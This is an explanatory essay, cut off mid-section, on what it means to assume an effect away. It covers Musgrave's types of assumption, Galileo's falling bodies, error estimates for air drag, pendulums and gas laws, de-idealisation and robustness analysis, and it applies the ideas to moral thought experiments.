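# Idealised models in ethics and physics: what it means to assume away an effect, and when abstraction misleads

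## What does it mean to assume an effect away?

Idealisation means studying something complicated by deliberately assuming things about it that are false. Physicists calculate how bodies fall as if there were no air. Economists reason about markets in which every buyer knows every price. Moral philosophers do something that at least looks similar when they ask what an agent ought to do if the agent knows for certain what each choice will bring about. They all hope to learn something about the complicated case from the simple one, and their critics object that nobody lives under the assumed conditions.

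Philosophers of science have supplied most of the vocabulary for this dispute, and a simple example can introduce it. A ball falls from a table 75 centimetres high. A student calculating its speed when it reaches the floor will usually ignore the air, multiply the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second, every second) by the time of fall (0.39 seconds), and answer 3.8 metres per second. The room contains air, so what does it mean to ignore it in the calculation?

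### Leaving out, saying something false, and being inexact

A model is a simplified system, described or imagined, that people study to learn about something else, called the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* counts physical objects as models too, such as a small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel to learn about a real one. The student's model is a ball falling through empty space, and the target is the ball in the room.

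The student can leave air out of the description in two ways. One is abstraction, which means saying that the ball starts from rest and gravity pulls it down, without mentioning air. Everything in that description is still true. The other is idealisation, which means assuming that there is no air, and that is false. The philosopher of economics Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, insists that the falsehood is deliberate. People withdraw an error, a lie or a hypothesis once it is shown to be false, but everyone knew from the start that the idealisation was false, so pointing this out is no objection to it. Mäki also reserves the word "idealisation" for assumptions that push some quantity to an extreme, usually zero or infinity. On that usage, assuming half the true air resistance would distort the facts without idealising them.

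The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished omission from falsehood in ethics in 1987, as part of an argument about which people moral theories describe. The distinction is useful but not always easy to apply. Suppose the student writes only that the ball's acceleration equals *g*, without mentioning air. Because the equation gives the ball's total acceleration, writing it is much the same as asserting that drag is zero. Authors disagree about such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith hold that an abstraction leaves out some features without stating anything false, while Nancy Cartwright, Alan Musgrave and Mäki allow that an abstraction can be false when it neglects something that makes a causal difference. The narrower usage has the advantage of giving omission and false statement separate names.

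Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, cuts the subject along another line. He asks whether the speaker has brought in a second system, and his example happens to be a falling body. Let a body of unit mass fall through a medium that resists it weakly, with a resistance proportional to its speed. Its speed *v* then obeys

dv/dt = g − kv,

where *k* measures the strength of the resistance. If the body starts from rest, the solution is

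v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When *k* is small and the fall has only just begun, the first term does nearly all the work. Take *k* to be 0.01 per second, an invented but modest figure. After 0.39 seconds the first term gives 3.8 metres per second, and the second takes away less than a hundredth of a metre per second. (Real drag on a ball in air grows more nearly with the square of the speed. The pattern is the same.)

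Norton distinguishes approximation from idealisation. Saying that a ball falling through air moves at *v = gt* is an approximation, because it describes the real ball slightly wrongly. Imagining a second ball of the same weight in a vacuum, where *v = gt* is exactly true, and using it as a stand-in for the first is an idealisation. The stand-in can also be a real object. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how blocks stack, but not if the question is how they float. Norton calls the step from the inexact formula to the second system "promotion" and the step back "demotion". Demotion always works, since one can forget the imagined ball and keep the formula, but promotion sometimes fails because taking a quantity all the way to zero or infinity may leave no system with the properties one wanted.

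O'Neill asks whether a description adds a falsehood, while Norton asks whether it adds a second object, and the answers can differ. "About 3.8 metres per second" is strictly false of the ball in the room, but it doesn't refer to another ball. Readers of both literatures can expect such differences. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg looked back over thirty years of writing on the subject and saw little evidence that the writers were converging.

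### Three readings of "ignore air resistance"

We can know that the student has assumed something false without knowing what the student is claiming. The most useful way to find out comes from a debate in economics. In 1953 Milton Friedman responded to the criticism that economic theory had unrealistic assumptions. He argued that significant theories have unrealistic assumptions, and that the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic they are. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had confused three types of assumption, any of which can be expressed in the same words.

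"Ignore air resistance" may be a negligibility assumption: air has too small an effect on this ball to matter. This is a claim about the real ball, and it may well be true even though the room is full of air. Whether it is true depends on what the answer is for. An error of a hundredth of a metre per second doesn't matter to a student checking a sum, but it may matter a great deal to someone calibrating a timer. To refute the claim, a critic has to measure the fall and show that the discrepancy is larger than the purpose allows. The claim would fail for a toy balloon. With *k* at about 5 per second, Norton's equation predicts that the balloon will reach the floor at under 1.9 metres per second, about half the speed calculated without air. If the claim holds for the ball, the student can say that the real ball lands at 3.8 metres per second, within the stated margin.

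It may instead be a domain assumption, meaning that the law holds only where there is no air resistance. The balloon then doesn't count against the law, because it fell through air. To refute the law, a critic must pump the air out of a vessel and show that bodies in it don't fall as the law requires. But the student can no longer use the law alone to conclude anything about the ball in the room, because it also fell through air. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that thin air is close enough to none, which is a negligibility claim.

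The student may instead mean only to leave out air resistance for now, solving the easy equation first and putting the drag term back afterwards. Musgrave calls this a heuristic assumption, one that simplifies the development of a theory. Neither the balloon nor the vacuum pump bears on this assumption. It would count against the assumption if nobody knew what term to put back, or if the easy solution didn't help in finding the harder one. Until the student restores the term, 3.8 metres per second is an intermediate result, and the student should not report it as the speed of anything in the room.

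Musgrave also conjectures that theorists retreat from one of these readings to the next under criticism. A theorist starts with a negligibility assumption, meets a counterexample, and retreats to a domain assumption. After more criticism, the domain assumption becomes a heuristic one. The wording need not change at any point, so nobody notices that a claim about the world has been replaced by a plan for future work. For example, a student says that air does not matter to how the ball falls. A critic drops the balloon, and the student answers that the law was always about a vacuum. The critic points out that the room is not a vacuum, and the student says that this was only a first step. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but by the end the student is no longer claiming anything about how fast the ball lands.

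Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, refined the scheme. He separated negligible effects from undetectable ones, since a good enough timer will detect the air's effect on the ball even though the effect is negligible for most purposes. He also distinguished a theory's domain from its applicability, a distinction his later paper spells out. In that version, a model of an economy without foreign trade applies to closed economies and also to those whose trade is too small to matter, so stating where the model applies involves judging what is negligible. He added joint negligibility, for factors taken together, and renamed heuristic assumptions "early-step" assumptions, which makes it explicit that a later step is meant to follow. The later paper lists tractability separately, since someone may leave out the air only to make the calculation easier, with no plan to add it back.

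Musgrave holds that Friedman was wrong about all three types of assumption. Mäki agrees, except about early-step assumptions. Mäki's exception seems right, at least for the student, because a first step can't be faulted for being false if a second step follows.

### How Galileo got rid of the air

The method of assuming an effect away is older than the terms now used to describe it. In Galileo's dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), Salviati speaks for Galileo and Simplicio for Aristotle, who had taught that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight. Salviati argues that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a medium with no resistance. He says he has no such medium, so he relies on a series of media that resist less and less.

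In mercury, gold sinks and every other metal or stone floats. In water most of them sink, but at very different rates: an egg made of marble sinks a hundred times as fast as a hen's egg. When the same two eggs fall about ten metres through air, the marble one finishes no more than four finger-breadths ahead. The less the medium resists, the smaller the differences, so Salviati infers that it is "highly probable" that they would vanish in a vacuum. He is right to hedge, because a trend across three media does not by itself prove what would happen in a vacuum.

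Simplicio objects that over a long enough fall a lump of lead will leave an inflated bladder far behind. Salviati agrees, and uses this as evidence for his own view. He says the gap is less than a tenth of the distance after one cubit, a third after twelve, and nine tenths after a hundred, though these round numbers read more like illustration than measurement. The specific gravities of lead and bladder stay the same throughout the fall, and a constant cause ought to produce a constant ratio. The cause must therefore grow as the bodies fall. Air resistance does grow, because a faster body has to push the air aside faster. This argument is better than the trend alone because it identifies what causes the difference and explains why the difference should disappear without a medium.

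He then adds the effect of air. If lead weighs ten thousand times as much as air and ebony a thousand times as much, air should reduce the speed of the lead by one part in ten thousand and that of the ebony by one part in a thousand. When both are dropped from a tower of two hundred cubits, the lead should reach the ground less than four inches ahead of the ebony. A modern physicist would say that this calculation deals with buoyancy and that drag needs separate treatment. His procedure, which matters more than the figure, is to find the law for the simple case and then correct it for the real one.

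These pages contain examples of all of Musgrave's readings. The claim about a vacuum specifies a domain, the correction for lead and ebony completes an early step, and Salviati also argues that a small discrepancy is negligible. He says that, on Aristotle's account, a one-pound ball should have fallen only one cubit by the time a hundred-pound ball has fallen a hundred. In fact, the lighter ball is only two finger-breadths behind, and Salviati tells Simplicio not to use that small gap to excuse Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits.

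The dialogue also contains an argument that doesn't depend on a medium. If a slow stone is tied to a fast one, the slow one should hold the pair back, but the pair is heavier than either stone, so on Aristotle's principle it should fall faster. Salviati concludes only that bodies of the same material fall at the same speed whatever their weight, so he still needs to compare quicksilver, water and air to deal with lead and wool. Direct evidence from a vacuum came later. The Museo Galileo describes a late seventeenth-century apparatus, an evacuated glass tube in which a feather and a gold guinea dropped together reached the bottom at the same time.

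### From Galileo's method to a general account

Ernan McMullin, a historian and philosopher of science, made this into a general theory in his 1985 essay *Galilean Idealization*. He credits Galileo with seeing that one understands several intertwined causes by "first taking the causal lines separately and then combining them" (quoted in Bakshi 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). Scientists can separate the causes in two ways. In construct idealisation, they simplify the model and leave the world as it is, as the student did. In causal idealisation, they simplify the situation itself, either in the laboratory, as with an evacuated tube, or in thought, when no apparatus is good enough.

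McMullin wanted to show that such simplification need not lead science away from the truth. Scientists can later restore features they knowingly left out, or fill in features the first model left unspecified, as later work did with Rutherford's model of the atom. McMullin calls this "adding back". If the additions improve the model's fit with experiment and are not patches invented for that purpose, he argues, the original model probably had the structure roughly right, because otherwise the improvement would be hard to explain. Bakshi thinks this answer is too easy. The argument does depend heavily on telling patches from legitimate additions, because a flexible enough formula can be made to fit almost anything. Philosophers also dispute whether restoring factors is necessary to justify an idealisation. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) argues that philosophers have idealised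 the checking procedure itself.

Some people who ignore the air don't intend to add it back later. Weisberg distinguishes three kinds of idealisation, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) restate them in *Idealization*, stressing that each has its own justification. In Galilean idealisation, the kind McMullin described, the student ignores the air because the full equation is too hard. This justification is practical and should be temporary, so the student should include the air once a better computer or another year of mathematics makes that possible.

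A minimalist idealisation is meant to be permanent. The modeller wants to explain something, such as why a steel ball and a wooden one land at practically the same moment, and keeps only the factors that bring it about. The air isn't one of them, so including its effects would make the prediction a little more accurate but wouldn't improve the explanation, even if a faster computer made them easy to calculate.

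In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several incompatible models instead of seeking a single best one. A physicist treats the ball as a point to find how long it takes to fall, and as a springy sphere to find how high it bounces. The ball cannot be both, but nobody tries to merge the two descriptions, because accuracy, simplicity and generality trade off against one another and no single model does best on all of them. The idealisation is justified by what the models can do together.

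Mäki prefers to treat the minimal model as one use of idealisation rather than as a separate kind. He describes another use, less visible in Weisberg's list, in which the idealisation serves as a benchmark. The student measures the real landing speed, compares it with 3.8 metres per second, and tries to explain the difference. The explanation then comes from what the modeller left out, rather than from what the modeller kept, as it does in a minimal model.

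### Suppose nobody will ever find out

Mäki applies this analysis to political philosophy. John Rawls worked out his principles of justice by assuming full compliance, meaning that everyone accepts the principles and acts on them. One commentator describes the theory as excluding human failings only when they go beyond a reasonable extent. Mäki points out that this is a negligibility judgement, since it treats the smaller failings as too slight to matter. Musgrave's distinctions should also work for a single imagined case if they work for a whole society.

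A man promises a dying friend that he will pass some money on to the friend's nephew. After the friend dies, the man would rather give the money to a hospital, where it will do more good. The philosopher describing the case adds that nobody will ever find out that the promise was broken. This is a stipulation, a fact about the case that the philosopher simply declares to be true. It sets aside the nephew's anger and the man's reputation so that readers will consider the promise itself. The philosopher might then conclude that, given this stipulation, the man may give the money to the hospital.

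If the stipulation is a negligibility assumption, it means that in real cases of this sort, discovery is too unlikely, or would do too little harm, to change the verdict. People actually in the man's position may then take the conclusion as advice. But facts can refute the assumption. For example, a nephew may ask questions, or the friend may have written a letter before dying. The assumption can be false even if discovery is unlikely, because a small chance of something very bad can still change a decision.

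If secrecy is a domain assumption, the verdict applies only to promises that a person can break without any chance of discovery. A critic therefore cannot object that a letter or a curious nephew might expose the man, and has to argue about the secret case, perhaps by saying that the dead friend has a claim on him whether or not anyone is watching. But a man who cannot be sure of secrecy learns nothing from the verdict about what he should do.

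If the assumption is heuristic, the author must restore the risk of discovery in a second stage and give it some weight. A critic may object that the author never does this, or that restoring the risk brings in other moral considerations too. Once the nephew can ask about the money, the man may have to lie to him, and the lie is a new wrong that did not appear in the first stage.

The sentence "suppose nobody will ever find out" fits all of these equally well, so an author facing objections can shift from one to the next, as the student did. If the author answers the evidence about letters and nephews by saying that the case was only ever about perfect secrets, that is the first of Musgrave's retreats, and the author no longer has any advice for the man with the money.

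## How do physicists know that an effect can be ignored?

A student who ignores air resistance because its effect is too small to matter is making a claim about size that other people can check. Checking is easiest when someone has already solved the problem with resistance included, because the student can then compare the simple answer with the more accurate one. This has been done for a body falling through a weakly resisting medium.

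### How large is the error?

Norton's solution for a body falling from rest begins with the terms *gt* − *gkt*²/2, and ignoring the air means keeping only *gt*. In this example, *g* is 9.81 metres per second per second and *k* is 0.1 per second, ten times its value for the ball that fell from the table.

| Time since release | Speed without air (m/s) | Speed with air (m/s) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
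| 0.1 s | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.5% |
| 1 s | 9.81 | 9.34 | 5% |
| 10 s | 98.1 | 62.0 | 58% |

The rows differ only in time, yet the error grows from barely noticeable to unacceptably large. The percentage error depends only on the product *kt*, and is about half of *kt* when *kt* is small. A student who can tolerate an error of 1% may therefore ignore air resistance until *kt* reaches 0.02, which takes a fifth of a second here and two seconds if *k* is 0.01. The claim that air resistance is negligible is therefore incomplete without a time and a tolerance.

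The student can discover this without solving the full equation. The error in *gt* is never larger than the next term in the series, *gkt*²/2. After one second that term is 0.49 metres per second and the actual error is 0.47. After ten seconds the term is 49 and the error is 36. A cruder test is to calculate the drag at the speed given by the simple formula. At 9.81 metres per second, the speed it gives after one second, the drag would be a tenth of the body's weight. At 98.1, the speed it gives after ten seconds, the drag would equal the weight, so the body should have stopped accelerating, although the formula assumes that it is still accelerating at the full rate. This contradiction is a good reason to stop using the formula well before then.

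Corrections also work only over a limited range. Keeping the second term improves the answer at one second to 9.32 metres per second, but at ten seconds it gives 49, which is 13 too low. At twenty seconds it gives zero, when the body is actually falling at 85 metres per second, and after that it wrongly gives an upward velocity.

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, recall two terms for idealisations. The philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Lawrence Sklar calls one controllable if scientists can use theory to work out how, and by how much, the idealised result will differ from the real one. Ignoring the air for ten seconds is controllable but not harmless, because the error is large but the student knows how large.

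The table assumes that drag is proportional to speed and that somebody has measured *k*. If either assumption is wrong, so are the figures. The student has checked the claim that air doesn't matter by relying on a theory of air, which is better supported than the claim but still an assumption. The reasoning also assumes that a small term has a small effect, which is usually but not always true.

A pendulum involves a different omission. The textbook formula for the time of one complete swing is T = 2π√(L/g), where *L* is the length, and it doesn't depend on how far the bob swings. Physicists derive it by replacing sin θ, to which the restoring force is proportional, with the angle θ itself, measured in radians. The two are equal only when the angle is zero. For a pendulum that swings out to a largest angle θ on each side of the vertical,

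true period / simple period = 1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …

The simple formula gives a period about 0.2% too short at 10 degrees and about 15% too short at 90 degrees. For a pendulum one metre long, it gives 2.006 seconds, while the true periods are 2.010 and 2.37 seconds. If a student timed ten of the smaller swings with a stopwatch, the formula's prediction would be off by four hundredths of a second, well within the error of timing by hand. A clockmaker who relied on the same formula at the same angle would build a clock that lost nearly three minutes a day. Norton declines to set a general standard because an error of 10% may be good in one setting and dreadful in another.

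### Two corrections to the gas law

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas, with *R* a constant. Its usual derivation assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Both assumptions are false of every gas. The van der Waals equation corrects them:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant *a* measures how strongly the molecules attract one another, *b* measures how much room they take up, and each gas has its own values. Setting both to zero gives the ideal law. Luo and Chua point out that the ideal law had therefore always contained two hidden quantities fixed at an unrealistic value.

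When the gas is thin, the van der Waals equation reduces to

PV/nRT ≈ 1 + (n/V)(b − a/RT)

and the last term is roughly the error in the ideal law. It shrinks as the gas spreads out, and heating weakens the part due to attraction. The ideal law is therefore most reliable at low pressure and high temperature.

For carbon dioxide, the usual tabulated values of the van der Waals constants are 3.64 for *a* and 0.0427 for *b*, in litres, bars and moles. For one mole at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre vessel, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994 bar, a difference of 0.4%. In a half-litre vessel the pressures are 49.9 and 40.0 bar, so the ideal gas law's result is 25% too high.

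The half-litre vessel also shows why it can be risky to check omissions one at a time. Suppose a chemist accounts for the size of the molecules but still ignores the attraction between them. The predicted pressure rises to 54.5 bar, which is further from 40.0 than the ideal law's prediction. Size raises the pressure and attraction lowers it, so leaving out both produces two errors that partly cancel. For a thin gas at about 1,030 kelvin they cancel almost completely, and the ideal law works well even though the molecules still take up space and attract each other.

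The van der Waals equation is an idealisation too, because it treats molecules as hard, featureless spheres, and its numerical errors are well known. But it fits real gases better than the ideal gas law does and, unlike that law, predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid.

### Can scientists put back what they left out?

McMullin bases his argument about adding back on cases like this, including Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed, as if infinitely heavy, and ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. The model still gave the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, correctly to three figures. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity and obtained the fine structure of the spectrum, small splittings in its lines that Bohr's model had missed. Sommerfeld's theory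 reduces to Bohr's at low speeds.

Galileo assumed that air resists a pendulum in proportion to the pendulum's speed, which allows physicists to solve the equation exactly. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, notes that real pendulums like Galileo's also meet resistance proportional to the square of the speed. This extra resistance measurably affects the period, but the ordinary method of adding small corrections breaks down over many swings. Physicists instead use a technique that assumes the pendulum will keep swinging regularly, with its amplitude changing slowly. Wayne considers this assumption ad hoc, because it comes from watching pendulums and not from the equation, and concludes that one of McMullin's model cases doesn't fit McMullin's account. That conclusion seems too strong if the question is whether anyone can check the simple formula, because a computer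 can solve the same equation step by step without assuming regular swings. Wayne's example does show that adding a force to an equation may be much easier than correcting the solution.

Knuuttila and Morgan object more broadly that philosophers imagine a scientist who starts with the whole complicated world, removes things from it, and can therefore put them back. They argue that scientists often start with something simple, such as a piece of mathematics borrowed from another field, and never had a full version to return to. Most of their examples come from economics, including Frank Knight's economic man of 1921, who had perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight later described him as a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning, because someone who knows everything never has to think. Making him ignorant would therefore also mean giving him the ability to reason, which is a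 much larger change than restoring a drag term.

They divide the work of making a model more realistic into four activities:

- Recomposing a model means adding causes that the modeller had left out. These may interact with the causes already there, and factors too small to matter separately may matter together.
- Reformulating it means changing its mathematics, which may be all that holds the parts together.
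- Concretising means giving an abstract idea some definite content, as health economists do when they turn "utility" into years of life weighted by their quality.
- Situating means fitting the model to a particular place and use. An anti-poverty programme that succeeds in one region may need different adjustments, or fail, in another.

None of these activities simply reverses an earlier simplification. Most of the difficulties don't arise for the falling body, because drag is one more force in an equation that already adds forces.

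Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, goes further and denies that we can separate the true parts of many models from the false ones. Philosophers often defend an idealised model by saying that its accurate parts account for its success and its inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant. Rice argues that this defence requires dividing both the world and the model into parts, then matching the relevant parts of the world to the accurate parts of the model. He asks which part of the ideal gas law is accurate. Its derivation assumes that molecules have no size, exert no forces, collide without losing energy, and have statistically independent velocities. Without these assumptions, physicists could not use the statistics needed to derive the law, so removing them all would not leave a simpler true law.

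He also argues that idealisations can distort factors that make a difference. For example, the Hardy–Weinberg law in genetics gives the proportions of different gene combinations in an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no mutation, migration or selection. Population size, mating patterns, mutation, migration and selection all affect how real populations evolve.

Rice is probably right that nobody can point to the true part of PV = nRT, but the carbon dioxide calculation doesn't require anyone to. The two pressures it compares are close in the large vessel and far apart in the small one. That is enough for a chemist who wants the pressure to within 1%, even if she can't say which assumption makes the law accurate. The objection is more serious for someone who wants the law to explain why gases behave as they do, which is Rice's main concern.

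In her 2017 book *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, Angela Potochnik called idealisation in science "rampant and unchecked". She argues that scientists use false assumptions everywhere and put little effort into removing them or controlling their influence, because they seek understanding more than truth. Currie's review of the book, *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, illustrates this with a model that predicts the size of the largest animal on an island from the island's area, the animal's diet and whether it is warm-blooded. The biologists who built the model left out other factors they knew mattered, including changes in the island's area over geological time. They hoped to describe broad patterns so that they could recognise and interpret departures from them, and did not expect their predictions always to be correct.

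"Unchecked" is a misleading word for this example, because someone who looks for departures from a model is comparing it with the world, even if she doesn't intend to change the model. Currie raises a different doubt, about whether idealisation is rampant. Potochnik counts as an idealisation any assumption that people make without regard to its truth, and many of these may only leave something out. If the word covers only actual misrepresentation, idealisation may not be so rampant.

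*Abandoning Veritism*, a more recent paper by Potochnik, narrows the disagreement by distinguishing an assumption from the law that scientists reach with its help. The assumption, such as that molecules are points, may be plainly false, but the law should still be approximately true of the gases it describes. Potochnik adds that scientists go on using the ideal gas law even where they could use van der Waals, because for some purposes they want to understand the simpler pattern. This is good evidence that they don't think an idealisation must be replaced as soon as possible, though they may still have needed to know where the simple law works.

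### Close enough to something better

Luo and Chua agree with these critics that nobody can restore everything a model omits, because nobody has a complete description of the world. But they think physicists never needed one to justify a model. If they had, Bohr's model would have had no justification in the 1920s, when physicists did not yet know what was inside a proton. Showing that a model is close enough to a more realistic description can give it some justification, within some range. That description may contain idealisations of its own, as the van der Waals equation does, as long as physicists have some reason to think that it describes the target better in the respects that matter.

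Luo and Chua say that whether a model is "close enough" depends on its purpose but isn't arbitrary. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions. Astronomers replace sin θ with θ, as in the pendulum formula. The resulting error makes no difference to any of their work if it is a few millionths of an arcsecond, but a thousandth of an arcsecond is too large for the finest measurements of position. The astronomer chooses what to measure, but her choice doesn't change the size of the error or the precision of the telescope. She must choose her tolerance before she sees the error, since otherwise any model could pass.

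The tidiest check, which Luo and Chua call intra-model, stays within one family of equations. The physicist takes a quantity that the simple model sets to zero or infinity, gives it a realistic value, and shows that the results approach those of the simple model as the quantity returns to that limit. The falling-body model passes this check at any fixed time as *k* goes to zero, and the gas law passes as *a* and *b* go to zero. Luo and Chua admit that the check is often unavailable. There may be no single quantity to vary, which is how they understand Rice's point, or the results may jump when the quantity reaches its limit.

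An inter-model check compares different families of models. The main example is the black hole. The first mathematical descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained a singularity, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. For a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry had created the singularity. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without assuming symmetry. Their theorems did assume a "trapped surface", a region from which even outgoing light is pulled inwards. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed how such surfaces could form from quite general starting conditions.

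Each step removed a doubt about the one before, but the comparison was looser than it is for gases because the meaning of "singularity" changed. In the early models it meant infinite curvature, while in the theorems it means that the path of some particle or light ray ends and cannot be continued. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Luo and Chua say that the concepts are continuous, but it is still debatable whether the theorems confirmed the old result or a related one.

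Calculations of the energy in gravitational waves usually assume that space is flat infinitely far from the source, which is false. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli have argued that the assumption is harmless because the relevant quantity is almost the same at any sufficiently large distance. Engineers reason in the same way when they place a radio antenna far enough from a transmitter to treat the incoming signal as a simple wave. Radio waves certainly carry energy, so the parallel supports the claim that gravitational waves do too, but only to the extent that the two kinds of wave are physically alike. Luo and Chua acknowledge that one can dispute this similarity.

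A physicist may also have no better model to compare with, only measurements. A single successful prediction proves little, since it may be luck. Luo and Chua look for a history in which physicists refine a model, the gap between prediction and measurement shrinks, and the remaining gap is consistent enough to indicate what is missing. In the case of the falling body, a student who knew nothing about drag but could time very precisely would find that the formula overestimates the speed by 0.005 metres per second after a tenth of a second, and by 0.47 after one second. The error grows about a hundredfold when the time grows tenfold, which is the pattern expected from a force that grows with speed rather than from a badly set clock.

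The Moon's orbit is slightly elongated, and its long axis slowly turns. The first calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate, an error large enough to make people doubt the law. Alexis Clairaut then worked out the next set of terms in the same calculation and found that they supplied the missing half, so the error had come from leaving those terms out rather than from the law.

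Measurements can also lead physicists to abandon a model or to take it more seriously. Physicists refined the Bohr model repeatedly, but it still disagreed with experiments on systems other than hydrogen, so they had begun to abandon it even before Erwin Schrödinger's theory replaced it. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows pointing up or down. Physicists regarded it as a curiosity until the 1960s, when they could compare it with new measurements of gases near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. One number describing that behaviour was about 4.2 by experiment. Older theories gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.2, which was only slightly closer. Luo and Chua put more weight on later refinements to both the model and the experiments, which brought the numbers closer together.

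McMullin would not have been satisfied with this, because he distrusted corrections that scientists could justify only by their success. He thought a model that needed such corrections remained suspect however well it predicted. Luo and Chua reply with the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. In 1949 Freeman Dyson said that its methods should rest on their success in applications, because nobody had derived them satisfactorily. A better theoretical justification came in the 1970s. Physicists seem to have had some reason to trust the theory before then, since it was one of their most accurate. But successful predictions support a model only in conditions like those in which they were tested. Someone who had measured only the first tenth of a second of a fall would find *gt* very accurate, but it could still be 58% out at ten seconds.

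Luo and Chua are willing to give up the word "de-idealisation" for comparisons of a model with measurements, or with a model of something else, which some readers may think are too different from restoring an omitted factor. They also don't insist that anyone adopt the more realistic model after the check. A chemist can use the van der Waals equation once to find out where the ideal gas law is safe to use, and then go back to the ideal gas law.

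### When several false models agree

Sometimes nobody can build a more realistic model. The biologist Richard Levins faced this problem in 1966, when he estimated that an unsimplified population model might need a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations, which nobody could solve and whose solution would mean nothing to anybody. But with a simplified model, one could never be sure whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications.

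He proposed building several models that share the biological assumption of interest and simplify everything else differently. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. This method, called robustness analysis, differs from de-idealisation, as Lisciandra (2016) insists in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling*, although writers often conflate the two. De-idealisation uses a more realistic model to justify a less realistic one, whereas the models in robustness analysis may all be equally unrealistic, and the support comes only from their agreement.

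In the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard model of predators and prey, a modeller might vary the assumption that each predator's catch rises in a straight line as prey become more common. No real predator's catch keeps rising this way, since even a lynx surrounded by hares eventually stops eating. The modeller can replace the line with a curve that levels off and see which results still hold.

Philosophers have doubted that false models can support one another in this way. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen report a suspicion that the method is too good to be true. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that it tries to confirm a claim without any new observation. The models may also share a false assumption, and then their agreement may show only what follows from it. Suppose a hundred students calculate how fast a ball and a toy balloon fall, using different shapes, heights and numerical methods,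 but all leaving out the air. They will all find that the ball and the balloon land together. A real balloon would land later, and agreement from more students who left out the air would not correct the result.

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg answers Orzack and Sober with a fuller account of the procedure. As Rice describes it, the modeller identifies the result the models share, then their common structure, and then matches that structure to causes in the real system. The students' calculations fail at the last step, because there is air in the room. Varying the models can show that a result follows from their common assumptions, but showing that those assumptions hold takes other evidence.

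Fuller and Schulz, in *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021), argue that robustness can support a conclusion when the idealisations together cover all the possibilities in the right way. Modellers can seldom cover them all, but they can in the simple case of a body falling from rest through still air. Whatever the exact law of drag, the air can only slow the body. After one second it therefore cannot be moving faster than 9.81 metres per second, whether the drag is zero, proportional to the speed or proportional to its square, so the physicist doesn't need to know which law is true.

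Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, asks when modellers should use this method. Earlier writers recommended it especially for tractability assumptions, which modellers make only to keep the mathematics manageable. They reasoned that such assumptions often have no obvious realistic replacement, so the modeller can only replace one false assumption with another. Fuller shows that some tractability assumptions do have an obvious realistic replacement. Newton treated each planet as though it were the only one orbiting the Sun because nobody yet had the mathematics to include the pull of the others, but everyone knew what the realistic replacement was. Biologists often let a population vary continuously, allowing values such as 40.7 hares, although the correct alternative is obvious. There is little point in trying other false assumptions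 when the true one is available.

The shape of the predator's curve is harder to classify. In economics there may be no single correct curve, because people differ and change, so it makes sense to try several. For a particular predator, one curve may fit much better than the others, even if none fits exactly. If a result then disappears when the modeller switches to a worse curve, that doesn't count against the result. The philosopher James Woodward had made the same point about gravity. Replacing the inverse-square law with an inverse-cube law gives the wrong planetary orbits, but nobody regards this as a weakness in Newton's theory, because there is strong independent evidence for the inverse-square law.

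Fuller concludes that it matters whether a better assumption is available, not why the modeller made the original one. By that test, a physicist who has measured the drag on a falling body should include it in the equation. One who doesn't know how the drag depends on speed can try several laws and keep the results that hold under all of them.

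## When does ignoring a very small effect give the wrong answer?

Ordinary error estimates are based on the assumption that a small term has a small effect. The best-known exception is drag, where the small term is the viscosity of air (the friction between layers of air moving at different speeds).

Take a smooth ball with the size and weight of a tennis ball, flying at 30 metres per second. To compare a fluid's inertia with its friction, physicists use the Reynolds number,

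Re = UL/ν,

where *U* is the speed, *L* the size of the body and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For this ball it is about 130,000, so friction looks like a correction of less than a thousandth of one per cent. A theorist who drops it can solve the problem exactly, and finds that the air doesn't resist the ball at all. In fact the air pushes back with nearly one newton, more than one and a half times the ball's weight.

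### Why a frictionless fluid exerts no drag

The calculation assumes a steady flow with constant density and no viscosity. It also assumes the flow is irrotational, meaning small parcels of fluid don't spin as they travel. Only relative motion matters, so we can treat the ball as stationary and the air as moving past it.

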